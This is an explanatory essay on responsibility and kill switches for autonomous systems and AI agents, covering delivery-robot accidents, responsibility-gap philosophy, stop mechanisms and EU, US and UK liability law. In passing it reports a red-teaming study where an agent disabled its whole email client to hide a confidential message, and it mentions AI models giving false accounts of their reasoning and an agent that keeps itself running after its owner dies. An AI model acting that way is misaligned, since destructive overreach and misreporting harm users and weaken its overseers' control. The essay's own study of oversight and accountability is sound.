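# Shared responsibility and kill switches for autonomous systems

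## What do responsibility and a kill switch mean for a machine that acts on its own?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, some weapons and some trading programs. AI agents are another example. They are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal by using tools, accounts and other software. Usually a person picks the task and the system works out how to do it, sometimes in ways nobody expected. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent.

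A machine that acts on its own creates two practical problems. First, if it hurts someone, several people and organisations have usually contributed, and somebody must decide who pays, who deserves blame and who has to prevent a repeat. Second, somebody must be able to halt the machine while it is running, with what most people call a kill switch.

On 22 September 2023, a six-wheeled Starship Technologies food-delivery robot passed a 73-year-old parking attendant at a garage entrance on Arizona State University's campus in Tempe. As she walked behind it, it reversed and knocked her down. It then drove forward a few feet and reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024) draws on the report of a police officer who watched video of the accident and found that it matched her account.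 Starship told 404 Media that the robot had touched a pedestrian at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle. The officer saw nothing in front of the robot when it changed direction the second time. The police did not charge or cite the company.

By July 2026 the attendant had sued. She says the accident fractured her spine, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She is suing for negligence and for strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that the defendants are Starship and an unnamed remote operator, who she alleges either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into her. The video shows that the robot hit her, but why it reversed is still in dispute.

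### Who contributed

Five roles recur in cases like this one. One company may fill several of them.

| Party | In the Tempe case | What it usually knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: designs the system or trains the model on which it runs | Starship's engineers | How the system behaves in tests, and its known failures | The driving software and its built-in limits |
| Manufacturer: puts the finished product on the market under its own name | Starship | Hardware faults, and complaints from every site | Brakes, sensors, warnings, recalls |
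| Deployer: puts the system to use in its own activity | Starship's delivery service | The routes, the crowds and the busy hours | Where and when robots run, and how many staff watch them |
| Operator: runs or supervises the system while it is working | The remote operator | What the cameras and alerts show at that moment | Steering and braking, if the connection allows |
| Decision-maker: authorised the use | Whoever at the company and the university approved robots on campus | The expected benefits, and the risks that others report | Whether the service starts, continues or ends |

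Elsewhere, different organisations hold the roles. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light and collided with a city bus. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, puts the number of injured at nine. It was a Bolt delivery robot operated by Starship, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports that a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company. In Chicago the decision-maker is visible, because the city's robot programme will lapse after May 2027 unless the city council acts, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

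None of these parties sees the whole system. Developers know their product's limits but not how customers will use it. The firm that uses it knows the setting but may never hear about failures that others have already found. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings don't reach that firm: suppliers keep them confidential, suppliers don't realise they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when one firm's component is combined with another's. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the firm that uses the system in a regulated activity, but would also have regulators examine what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

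Legal labels don't always match these roles. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* makes the business that runs a delivery robot its "operator" for traffic law. An employee controlling the robot becomes the operator only by acting outside the job. Ordering a delivery or dispatching the robot does not by itself make someone the operator.

### Five kinds of responsibility

People who argue about an accident often use the word "responsible" in different senses without noticing. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: being a cause, having a role with tasks and duties, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. It helps to keep accountability apart as a fifth, meaning the duty to explain what happened and answer for it. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something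 else, namely deserving blame.)

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. Under the test Porter and colleagues adopt, something is a cause of an event if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce the event. The robot's reversal and the attendant's step behind it were both causes by this test, although nobody would call her step a fault. People so easily mistake cause for fault that NHS England has advised its patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all. Porter and colleagues think this goes too far. Causation is necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability, and investigators who avoid it lose what they most need to learn from.

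Moral blame also requires that the person had a practical choice, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of the care that people owe one another. A remote operator who saw the attendant lying behind the robot and reversed anyway would meet all these conditions, but an operator whose video had frozen without warning would not.

Legal liability, here meaning a duty to compensate for harm, does not always require blame. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If the attendant proves that a defect in the robot injured her, Starship may have to pay even if its engineers did everything a careful engineer would do. An employer may likewise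 have to pay for an employee's negligence without having been negligent itself.

Accountability means explaining what happened, and paying compensation does not replace that explanation. When 404 Media asked Starship about the second reversal, a spokesperson declined to comment in detail on individual cases and said the company's insurer was handling the matter. A company may owe a reporter no more than that, but a court or regulator can demand an explanation. Whether the company can give one depends on what its robots record.

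Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning that someone has a duty to carry out a future task. GRASP Lab reports that after one of the delivery company Coco's robots crashed in Chicago, the company attributed the accident to its remote operators rather than to a sensor. It reminded the operators that robots must never travel through bus shelters, and keeping the robots out is now part of their job. Assigning such a task can be unfair from the start. Porter and colleagues would ask whether the task is clear, suits the setting, is achievable with the support available and is compatible with the person's other duties. A rule that a human must take over instantly from a self-driving vehicle, for example, is not achievable.

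The robot can be responsible in only two of the five senses. It can cause a fall, and engineers can give it a task. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons, and that it cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The law does treat companies as persons, and most philosophers accept that they can bear moral duties. So only people and organisations can deserve blame for what a robot does. When no person or organisation deserves it, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

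### What counts as a kill switch

A kill switch is any mechanism meant to halt a system quickly when normal control has failed or is too slow. The red button beside an escalator is one. An ordinary shutdown follows a sequence of steps that protects the equipment, while a kill switch skips some of those steps to stop the machine faster. Designers try to make it simple enough for a frightened person to use. In software, a kill switch may be a command, a cancelled credential or a severed connection rather than a button.

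Several weaker measures get the same name, and they do different things:

- Pausing holds the system where it is, with its task intact, so that it can resume.
- Slowing lets it carry on but gives people more time to notice and react. A company might limit its robots to a crawl near a school.
- Withdrawing access leaves the program running and takes away the accounts, passwords or tools through which it acts.
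- Rolling back replaces the current version with an earlier one. This cures a fault that came with an update, but not a fault that the older version shares, and it does nothing for anyone already hurt.

A company can also restrict a system without doing any of these. According to The Machine Record, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated the Tallinn collision, but left them running elsewhere.

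For AI agents, withdrawing access is often the closest thing to a kill switch. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) calls revoking an agent's identity and authorisations a hard stop, and reducing its permissions or access to tools a soft stop. Cancelling one login might not be enough, because an agent may have passed part of its work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual kill switch that deals with this by linking the credentials, so that revoking one invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of the agent's sub-agents. Where a full stop would cause heavy losses, the proposal would narrow what the agent may do instead of ending its work.

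A halted system can still do harm, so engineers aim for a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. The European Union's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define that state. A single definition could hardly cover every machine. A delivery robot that is close to harmless when stopped on a wide pavement is a hazard when stopped in a traffic lane. A chemical plant that stops abruptly can release the substance its operators were trying to contain. An AI agent might halt after making a payment but before placing the matching order.

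People can also disagree about whether a system reached a safe state. In Tallinn the bus company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes.

### Why stopping and responsibility belong together

Responsibility usually requires knowledge and control. According to Reed and colleagues, existing regulation assumes that people can foresee and contain the risks of a process, and so can answer for it. Autonomy weakens that assumption because the system may do something nobody foresaw, and do it before anyone can react. A working kill switch restores some control. Its holder can end what the machine is doing, but cannot choose what it does instead or undo what it has already done.

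The robot in Tempe reversed twice. By the police account, its first change of direction was abrupt, and a person watching over a video link may not have had time to prevent the blow. Before reversing again, however, the robot drove forward a few feet with the attendant on the ground behind it, and someone with a live picture and a working brake might have held it still then. If the remote operator had both, the operator should answer for not using the brake. If the operator had neither, it is more useful to question whoever decided how many robots one person should watch, how much delay the connection could have, and whether a robot that has just hit something should stay put until a human releases it.

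Arizona law leaves much of this open. FOX 10 Phoenix describes a requirement for an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it. A lawyer who spoke to KYMA also described a real person monitoring it, along with at least $100,000 of insurance on each robot. The provision on operators is looser, requiring a human agent "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control". A person who is capable of monitoring need not be watching at the time, and the word "or" means that person might not be able to brake the robot either. Insurance helps an injured person collect compensation, but it doesn't stop the robot.

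The law does not give the person in danger a way to stop the robot either. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1226. Equipment* (2023) requires every delivery robot to have brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop and a marker with the owner's name, contact details and an identification number. It does not require a stop button for passers-by. The attendant could feel what the robot was doing, but the law guaranteed her at most the owner's contact details. For this reason, Perez treats stopping as a legal and institutional practice rather than a device. Besides a means of halting the system, this practice requires someone with the authority to use it, evidence that justifies doing so, and a rule about whose knowledge counts.

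Those powers also work at different speeds. A remote operator has seconds to act, a company can take a fleet off the streets within hours or days, and a city council may need months to end a programme. The three therefore differ in what they could have known and done in that time.

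## Can there be harm for which nobody is to blame?

Suppose an investigation into the Tempe accident found that Starship's engineers had tested the reversing software properly, that the remote operator had no time to react, and that the university had good reason to think the robots safe. The attendant would still have been hurt, and nobody would have done anything wrong. Such accidents happen without robots too, as when a well-kept tyre bursts. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps make the stronger claim that learning machines will regularly cause blameless harm because of the way they work.

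### A machine its maker cannot predict

The argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has five premises:

1. A person is responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in the light of them. Matthias calls this control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control, because it describes what the machine will do in normal use. The operator answers for what happens within that description, and the manufacturer for anything outside it. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
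3. A machine that learns on the job has no fixed description. Its behaviour depends partly on what it has met since it left the factory, and a programmer cannot read off what a neural network has stored. Learning by trial and error also requires errors, so the maker has to permit some.
4. The operator cannot take over the maker's control. Either the machine has information that the operator lacks, or it works too fast, with too many variables, for a person to follow.
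5. Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

If all five hold, nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to fairly be held responsible for them. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this particular wait.

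Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate matter. He also argues that statistics do not help determine who is responsible for an error, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum guarantees nothing about any one lift. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a manufacturer that knows how often its lifts strand people has some foresight and can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

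The gap also existed before learning machines, though they would make blameless losses more common. Matthias describes a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth, with no learning involved. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. He agrees that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss.

### Ruling out the suspects one by one

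Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crime charge. Sparrow considers three possible defendants.

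The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007. But once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and punishing the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

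The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, which could be responsible only if it were a fit subject for punishment. It would therefore have to be able to suffer in a way that people could take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Requiring a human to approve every attack would only postpone the problem, because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam the link to the human.

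Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own enough to escape their commander's control but are too young to be responsible themselves. The comparison weakens his argument, since few people would excuse a warlord for a massacre just because he could not predict whom the children would shoot. Sparrow could answer that arming children is wrong in itself, while fielding a well-tested weapon might not be. But then the officer's responsibility depends on how carefully the army chose and tested the weapon, rather than on how autonomous it is. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke rejects the search for a single culprit because a chain of command already distributes responsibility among its members.

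### Too many contributors

An older difficulty, the "problem of many hands", looks similar. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, observing that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum found the same problem in computing, where large teams build systems out of other people's components. She also identified three habits that make it worse: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

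In the problem of many hands, there is usually some fault, but it is spread thinly or hard to find. In Matthias's cases, even a complete record of what everyone did would show no fault. Good records and clear duties therefore help when ten people were each a little careless, but they cannot identify anyone to blame when everyone took proper care.

The two problems can overlap, because a group can do something for which no member seems responsible even when all the facts are known. Suppose a committee of three will approve a delivery service only if the brakes are adequate and the route is safe. One member believes both conditions are met, another believes only that the brakes are adequate, and the third believes only that the route is safe. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the service starts, although two of the three members think it should not. *Higher-Order Responsibility*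 (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that if a procedure of this kind never leaves a gap in responsibility, and never splits responsibility for different aspects of the outcome among different people, then one person must be dictating the result.

There can be harm for which nobody is to blame even when no machine is involved. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap always reduces to an older problem, either the problem of many hands or the responsibility of groups that act as agents in their own right.

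AI agents seem to combine the two. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that no user, developer or deployer fully controls an agent, and that its behaviour also reflects standing instructions, user requests, tools and other agents. In practice, ordinary fault may be easier to find than a gap in responsibility. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. One agent was supposed to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the information was gone. The team had deliberately given its agents unrestricted use of the command line and no limits on their tools, and people had prompted most of what the agents did. A company that set up its agents that way for real work could hardly plead lack of control, even if the particular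 behaviour was hard to predict.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The dispute comes down to four claims. Each is plausible, but they conflict:

- People are responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
- Nobody can foresee or control some of the harm that learning machines do.
- When a machine seriously harms someone, some person or organisation should be responsible.
- People will go on using these machines.

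Matthias thinks society will keep the machines and so will face harm that nobody is responsible for. Sparrow would give up the machines, at least in war. Those who deny that there is a troubling responsibility gap have to reject one of the other claims.

Johannes Himmelreich denies that control is missing. As Oimann and Tollon summarise his view in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), a commander who cannot control whether a weapon causes a particular harm still controls the risk of it. This argument brings back the statistical foresight that Matthias set aside. It works well for risks that somebody measured or should have measured, but less well for kinds of failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. It may also make the commander responsible for taking the risk rather than for the deaths. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026),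 Burgess similarly argues that whoever accepts an AI agent's output and acts on it is responsible for doing so, because they could have refused, and that the agent's owner has final responsibility for the agent. This assumes a real chance to refuse, and Burgess concedes that users often accept a tool's terms with little thought.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doubts that these gaps are a problem. Champagne (2025), in *'Responsibility' plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'*, replies that a gap that bothers no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This objection is mostly about words. Königs could call the gap an "absence of blame" instead, and it would still be unclear what the injured person loses, because compensation and safer design do not require anyone to be at fault.

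In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a serious harm but no suitable target exists. They may then punish an unsuitable one, such as an operator with little control, whom Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In 2022, however, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare a person the guilt of making it. This narrow defence does not cover a robot that knocks down a pedestrian, since nobody had to choose between two wrongs. Organisations would also be tempted to describe ordinary carelessness as tragedy.

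Daniel Tigard questions where the requirement of control comes from. Oimann and Tollon divide theories of responsibility into two camps. In one, facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether they are responsible, and other people's reactions should follow those facts. In the other, which began with the philosopher Peter Strawson, practices such as resenting people and demanding explanations make someone responsible. Tigard, who belongs to the second camp, thinks these practices can adapt to new machines, so no responsibility gap opens. Oimann and Tollon found no author who puts practices first and also believes in the gap, which helps to explain why the two sides so often fail to address each other's arguments. Tigard's view makes it hard to say when a practice is mistaken. Small children would not become blameworthy if people began to blame them, and neither would a powerless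 operator.

"Is there a gap?" may also be too coarse a question. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, list as follows:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they and the machine did |
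| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens |
| Active responsibility | Designers and users who know their duties and can carry them out |

Matthias and Sparrow write mainly about culpability. The other gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, and better records, training and job descriptions can narrow them.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

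Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver kills a child through bad luck, having done everything a careful driver should. If he said that it had nothing to do with him, people would be appalled. The child's parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener calls this duty to answer strict moral answerability. People have it, even if they are not at fault, when they caused a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

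He then replaces the driver with software. Carol has written a program that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither decision would have caused the crash alone, yet Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for all of it. Adding another responsible person does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. Someone whose faulty backup system was never used would not have to answer, because it caused nothing. Engineers, testers, regulators and users might all owe explanations after one accident. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias describes, and the practical difficulty is managing it.

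Kiener rejects the claim that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, though he admits that his argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. Kiener's position does fit how most people would expect the driver to behave. For Matthias, being responsible could mean either owing an explanation or deserving reactions such as resentment. Kiener identifies people who owe an explanation, but he does not show that any of them deserve blame.

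People might also volunteer to take responsibility. In *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener asked whether someone can become answerable by declaring that they are, much as giving consent changes what another person may do. For example, the head of a company might declare after an accident that she is answerable for it. That could matter a great deal to a victim, but victims can't rely on it because it is voluntary.

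### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to build systems so that somebody can always answer for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains these conditions and extends them to AI agents.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. In a case like Tempe, a delivery robot would meet the tracking condition if it held still because someone was lying behind it and would have reversed if the ground had been clear. It would meet the tracing condition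 if a particular person knew how reliably it detects people on the ground and accepted responsibility for its failures. A system can meet both conditions without anyone steering it, and might fail both even if a person approves its every action.

It matters which reasons the system tracks. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still not follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Herman Veluwenkamp argued that if a system should track what is right, rather than whatever its owner wants, those reasons may apply to everybody, and tracking them does not single out anyone as responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons depend on a person's role. A supervisor, for example, has duties to her own students that a stranger does not.

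The main example is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of the refusals are to students. Approving every message herself would remove the benefit of having an agent, and she would miss what matters if she looked only at weekly totals. So she states in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, what it should take into account and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises the instructions.

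This can be used to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. If she wrote and reviewed the instructions carefully and harm happened anyway, she owes an explanation but deserves no blame. If she was careless, she may deserve blame. If the system failed to follow sound instructions, its provider must answer for the harm. If no available system can meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues would not deploy one, a position close to Sparrow's.

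The proposal is more convincing for one person with an assistant than for a company with a fleet of agents. Baum and colleagues leave aside cases where several people share oversight, where agents negotiate with one another, or where the party in charge is an institution. Most commercial uses involve at least one of these. Baum and colleagues also warn that written instructions and regular reviews can end up satisfying a regulator without changing what the agent does.

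### Responsibility spread across a network

Luciano Floridi's 2016 account of distributed moral responsibility addresses harm that a group causes through many actions, none of them wrong on its own. For example, several companies might each send a reasonable number of robots down the same pavement and together force wheelchair users into the road. Floridi would hold every participant who helped cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though good grounds could excuse some of them.

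He combines three ideas. The first is backpropagation, from neural networks, in which a training program passes an error back through the network to correct each connection that contributed to it. The second is strict liability, from law, which ignores intention. The third is common knowledge, from logic, which means that all the participants know the rule and know that the others know it. Each therefore has a reason to watch what the group is doing before anyone gets hurt. The purpose is to correct the network of participants rather than give people what they deserve.

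Floridi's rule would be unjust as an account of blame because it leaves out foresight and control. It is a more reasonable way of deciding who must help to put things right, but it is very broad, since a customer who orders a sandwich also helps to cause the robot's journey. The rule needs a filter like Kiener's requirement that a person already had an obligation to guard against the harm, which would exclude most customers.

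Tibebu and Shemtaga have proved that, in a formal model of people and AI agents working together, four conditions on responsibility sometimes cannot all hold:

- Only those who contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody bears more than they could foresee.
- At least one participant bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The conflict arises when people and agents influence each other in a loop and the agents' autonomy passes a threshold. An agent's autonomy score is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If the smallest loop has *n* participants, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for one person and one agent and 0.8 for a loop of five. The same threshold comes from adding up shares of responsibility. If the autonomy score is *a* and each participant can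 bear at most 1 − *a* of the responsibility, *n* participants can bear all of it only when *a* is no higher than 1 − 1/*n*.

This means that responsibility is easier to allocate in larger loops, the reverse of what Thompson feared. The result also depends on treating responsibility as a fixed quantity to be shared out, which Kiener rejects. He would drop the condition that shares add up to the whole, and Floridi would drop the limit set by foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, but simulations cannot show which condition people ought to drop.

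*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, there may be nobody left whom a victim could realistically ask for an explanation. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the agent's funds to give the victim some money, although there would still be nobody to blame.

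## How does the law divide liability among those who build and use a system?

A court can make someone pay for an injury without finding that anyone deserves blame, but it needs a legal reason for choosing who pays. Usually the reason is that the defendant was careless, made a defective product, or is legally responsible for an employee or agent who did wrong. Judges and lawmakers developed these rules for tools, factories and human staff, and each rule is hard to apply to autonomous systems for a different reason.

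### Carelessness, defects and employees

Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm without it, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*). Suppose a rear sensor costs €50 per robot, and without it one robot in 10,000 will cause an injury with losses of €1,000,000. *P* × *L* is €100, so the company should have fitted the sensor.

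The test works only if somebody could have estimated *P*. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works. Asking the system for an explanation doesn't solve this, because an AI model can give a plausible but false account of its reasoning. A company with thousands of robots can estimate *P* by counting accidents, so the problem is greatest for new products and rare failures. The injured person also has to prove carelessness using test and design records that other people hold.

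Product liability depends on the safety of the product rather than the conduct of its maker. It suits products that are finished when they leave the factory, such as kettles. A delivery robot, however, may receive new software every few weeks, some of it from other firms, and may depend on a remote service that is not normally considered a product. A defect is also hard to define in a machine expected to make occasional mistakes. If robots injure fewer people per delivery than bicycle couriers do, a court has to decide whether one reversing error proves a defect.

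Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs, so it requires a person who did something wrong. The remote operator in Tempe was that person if they carelessly steered the robot into the attendant, but there may be no such person if the software made the robot reverse.

The law could hold companies liable for AI agents as it does for employees. Reed and colleagues see two difficulties with this. First, an agent may confuse correlation with cause or take risks that its user would never accept, and the user may be unable to detect or correct this. Second, even the law on human agents and machines does not make the person who relies on them liable for everything. Liability usually depends on what that person could foresee and what precautions they took.

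Liability is simpler for contracts. Reed and colleagues point to a model law from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. It binds the user of an automated contracting system to the deals the system makes, unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend.

### Blaming the machine

Air Canada tried to avoid liability in 2024 after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

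California has put the same idea into a statute, Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. AB 316 stops companies from shifting liability onto a machine that cannot pay, but it does not help a claimant who cannot prove negligence or a defect.

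In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published for consultation a draft legal statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. Under the draft, AI has no legal personality, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer can be for an employee. Claimants have to use ordinary rules such as negligence, under which a person or company may be liable for taking too little care in building, choosing or supervising the system. The statement is not binding, although courts may find it persuasive.

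### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union has changed its product liability rules more thoroughly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software. The recitals of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explain that this covers AI systems and any software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but not information. An AI agent that disables a heating system is therefore clearly within the rules. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice is a harder case, because a court might treat its answer as information.

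A manufacturer is any person or company that develops or produces a product, has one made and sells it under its own name, or develops one for its own use. A company that builds robots for its own delivery service can therefore be liable as a manufacturer even if it never sells one. The supplier of a defective component is also liable if the component went into the product with the manufacturer's consent. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, they can claim from a warehousing and dispatch firm. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

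The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who developed it are not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, the effects of connected products and any ability the product has to keep learning. A list of warnings cannot make a dangerous product safe. The European Parliament and Council also say in the recitals that a company that sells a machine that can start to act in ways nobody predicted, like Matthias's, should still have to pay for any harm that results. A product that needs an internet connection may be defective if it becomes dangerous when the connection drops.

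Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, a missing safety update or machine learning. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates. The directive does not itself require anyone to supply them. The manufacturer is not liable if the owner failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

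Anyone other than the original manufacturer who substantially modifies a product and then sells it or puts it into service becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Suppose a supermarket retrains a pavement robot to drive on roads. That changes the robot's purpose and creates new hazards, so the supermarket would probably be liable as a manufacturer, except for harm caused by a part the change did not affect. An update or continued learning can also be a substantial modification, so a robot first sold in 2025 might come under the new rules after a large enough update.

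### Proving a defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

If proof is still difficult, the court may have to presume part of the case:

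- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes that a proven defect caused the harm if defects of that sort typically cause harm of that kind.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that what they cannot fully prove is at least likely.

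The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Under such rules, a person in the Tempe attendant's position could argue that reversing towards someone on the ground is an obvious malfunction. The court would also presume a defect if Starship withheld the robot's logs from it, or if the law required the robot to keep logs and it had none. The claimant would not have to explain how the AI worked. According to the recitals, the claimant need only argue to the court that proof is excessively difficult.

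One defence brings back part of the responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. It is unclear how this defence fits with the recital on unexpected behaviour. A court might decide that the discoverable defect was the design that allowed the robot to develop dangerous habits, even if nobody could have predicted the particular habit. The defence would then give manufacturers of learning machines little protection.

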